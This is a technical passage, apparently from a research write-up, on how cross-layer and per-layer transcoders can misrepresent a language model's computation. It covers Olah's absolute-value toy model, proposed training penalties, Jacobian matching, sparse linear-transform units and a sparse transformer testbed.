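In true cross-layer superposition, the second MLP doesn't depend on what the first one wrote, so removing that from its input should hardly change its output. But in the Boolean model, removing $e$ and $g$ from the second MLP's input lowers $i$ from 1 to 0 when the original inputs make the expression true. The lookup dictionary would still give 1, because its feature reads only the original inputs.

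Amplification makes the test harder to interpret. In the earlier three-layer example, where each MLP amplifies what is already there, cutting the first link lowers the second output from 0.5 to 0, as it would for a separate step.

Lange and colleagues argue that the second MLP has computed something new if it writes in a direction largely perpendicular to what it read from the first. In the Boolean model, $i$ has its own direction, whereas an amplifier writes along the direction it reads. They call this evidence unambiguous, which is probably too strong for a real model. Crosscoder features for a single concept drift in direction from layer to layer, so an MLP whose output changes direction may sometimes only be relaying the concept. A nearly perpendicular output would still be strong evidence of a distinct step if the second MLP also depends on the first.

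The test is also easier in the toy model, where no other feature shares $u$'s directions. In a language model, other features do share them, so subtracting $u$ may disturb those features too. The researcher also has to choose $u$ without knowing the true circuit.

### How a single-layer transcoder can go wrong

Per-layer transcoders can't skip a whole layer in this way, but they can still misrepresent what happens inside one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in an informal note from Anthropic. The model takes a vector and returns the absolute value of each entry, using two neurons per entry:

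$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Trained on random sparse vectors, a transcoder finds these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature specifically for it, of the form

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

The ordinary features for the first three entries rotated so that they no longer activated on $p$. The model treats $p$ like any other vector, so the transcoder had memorized something the model had not.

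The sparsity penalty favors the special feature because $p$ then needs only one active feature instead of three. Here $\lambda$ is the feature's scale, not the sparsity coefficient. Olah varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and the amount of repetition, and found that their product controlled whether such features formed.

A small change to the input reveals the error. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature correctly writes $(1, 1, 1)$ in the first three entries when the input is $p$. If the first entry of the input falls to 0.9, the model returns $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the feature writes $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. All three of the transcoder's outputs change because each depends on all three inputs, whereas each of the model's outputs depends only on the corresponding input.

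Language models train on a lot of repeated text, such as licenses, and may well memorize it. A memorizing feature in a transcoder can therefore be correct, but the transcoder might learn the same feature even if the model hasn't memorized anything.

Olah notes that replacing one layer at a time limits how much a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model's state after each nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that agreed on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. A CLT also has to match the output of every MLP, but it is less constrained because it can calculate a later output from an earlier state without going through the states in between.

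### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to how CLTs are trained, none of which they had tested systematically. They think the most promising is a penalty that adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers, instead of measuring the length of all the vectors joined together. With $N$ equal vectors, the total would grow in proportion to $N$, as it does for separate features.

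When Hansen tried this penalty on Qwen 3, L0 varied between layers almost as it had before. The tanh probably explains some of that. For four decoder vectors with $ar = 1$ and $c = 1$, adding the lengths raises the quantity inside the tanh from 2 to 4, but the penalty rises only from $0.96\lambda$ to $1.00\lambda$. Four separate features would still have a total penalty of $3.05\lambda$. Adding the lengths can remove the single feature's advantage only when the feature is weakly active or the penalty doesn't level off. Hansen suggested that an additional penalty on decoder lengths might help.

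Another proposal is to limit how far a feature can write, say to five layers. In a model with 80 layers, this would also cut the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400. The CLT could still merge short amplification chains, and a feature in the first layer could no longer write directly to the last MLP. But any range of two layers or more would still allow the shortcut in the Boolean model, and several short skips can follow one another.

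Evidence from crosscoders gives some support to restricting cross-layer weights. According to *fmxcoders*, standard crosscoders spread their decoder lengths evenly over the layers, yet only one or two layers effectively drive each feature. The paper attributes this partly to unconstrained cross-layer parameters. Crosscoder features read several layers at once, while CLT features read only one, so the result may not apply to CLTs.

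A penalty on uneven L0 would address the symptom more than the cause. Some layers may do little on a given token, and the penalty would push the CLT to add spurious features for them.

The researchers also suggest rewarding features whose activations track the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests a related idea on per-layer transcoders by initializing each encoder vector near a neuron's input direction instead of at random. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead features. A CLT initialized this way might keep more features that belong to a particular layer, but its loss would still let them write to later layers.

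### Matching how the output responds

Olah proposes penalizing the difference between the Jacobians $J$ of the transcoder and the MLP, so that both respond alike to small changes in their input. Comparing two complete Jacobians would be very expensive, so training can use random vectors $v$ instead. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\bigl\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\bigr\|^2 .$$

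In the absolute-value example, adding this term to the loss removed the memorizing feature, though some ordinary features remained slightly rotated. A transcoder can also exploit the loss by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to an L1 penalty, but they have a large effect on the derivatives. The tanh penalty reduces this problem.

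A perfect match may not be desirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, a change to the input slightly affects those other things too. Olah expects one large effect for the feature and nine small effects that are by-products of superposition and that a good dictionary should leave out.

The penalty's effect on a CLT depends on which derivative it uses. Suppose it compares how each MLP's output responds to that MLP's own input in the model and in the dictionary. In the Boolean model, $i$ rises one for one with $e$ and $g$ when the expression is true. In the lookup dictionary, $i$ doesn't respond to them at all, so the penalty would penalize the shortcut. But it would also penalize legitimate cross-layer decoder vectors, because their features read an earlier layer and so their contributions don't respond to the later MLP's input either. A strong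 penalty would therefore push a CLT towards being a set of per-layer transcoders.

Suppose instead that the penalty compares how $i$ responds to the original inputs, through both layers together. On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the model computes

$$i = (a-b-1)+(c-d-1)-1 = a-b+c-d-3,$$

so its derivatives are $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. The lookup feature's derivatives are a quarter of these, in exactly the same direction, and a bias in its encoder could make them identical. This version of the penalty would leave merged features alone, but it would also miss the shortcut.

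Even within one layer, ordinary transcoders match the MLP's derivatives poorly, as the comparison on Gemma 3 4B showed. On Anthropic's 18-layer model, the match seems to get worse as transcoders grow. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, report this in a preliminary note and suggest replacing features with sparsely active linear maps:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t\, x .$$

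Much like a feature, each unit $t$ has a gate $\phi$ that determines whether it is active. But an active unit multiplies the input by a matrix, $U_tV_t$, instead of writing in one fixed direction as a feature does. For example, the model may do arithmetic by transforming a geometric representation of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders break such a calculation into many narrow lookup features, like those for 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

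Their units matched the MLP's derivatives substantially better than transcoders did at the same sparsity. Part of this advantage is built in, because one active unit can respond to many input directions, while an active transcoder feature responds to only one. The units also had lower reconstruction error for the same number of parameters on the middle layer of Haiku. However, they lack fixed decoder directions, which makes attribution graphs more cumbersome. They also replace one MLP at a time, so they don't provide the short paths of a CLT.

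Testing any of these remedies properly requires a language model whose real steps are known. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a candidate, a five-layer model trained on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active. Most of its neurons are easy to interpret. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons spread over the layers reproduce 95% of the probability the model gives to "eat".

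Korznikov and colleagues trained a per-layer transcoder on the middle layer, with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the MLP. Its normalized error was 0.01, but the closest match to each neuron's output vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.709, so the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately despite its nearly perfect reconstruction. A harder test would be to train a CLT on all five layers and check whether the intermediate neurons in circuits like the one for "eat" still have counterparts in their own layers.
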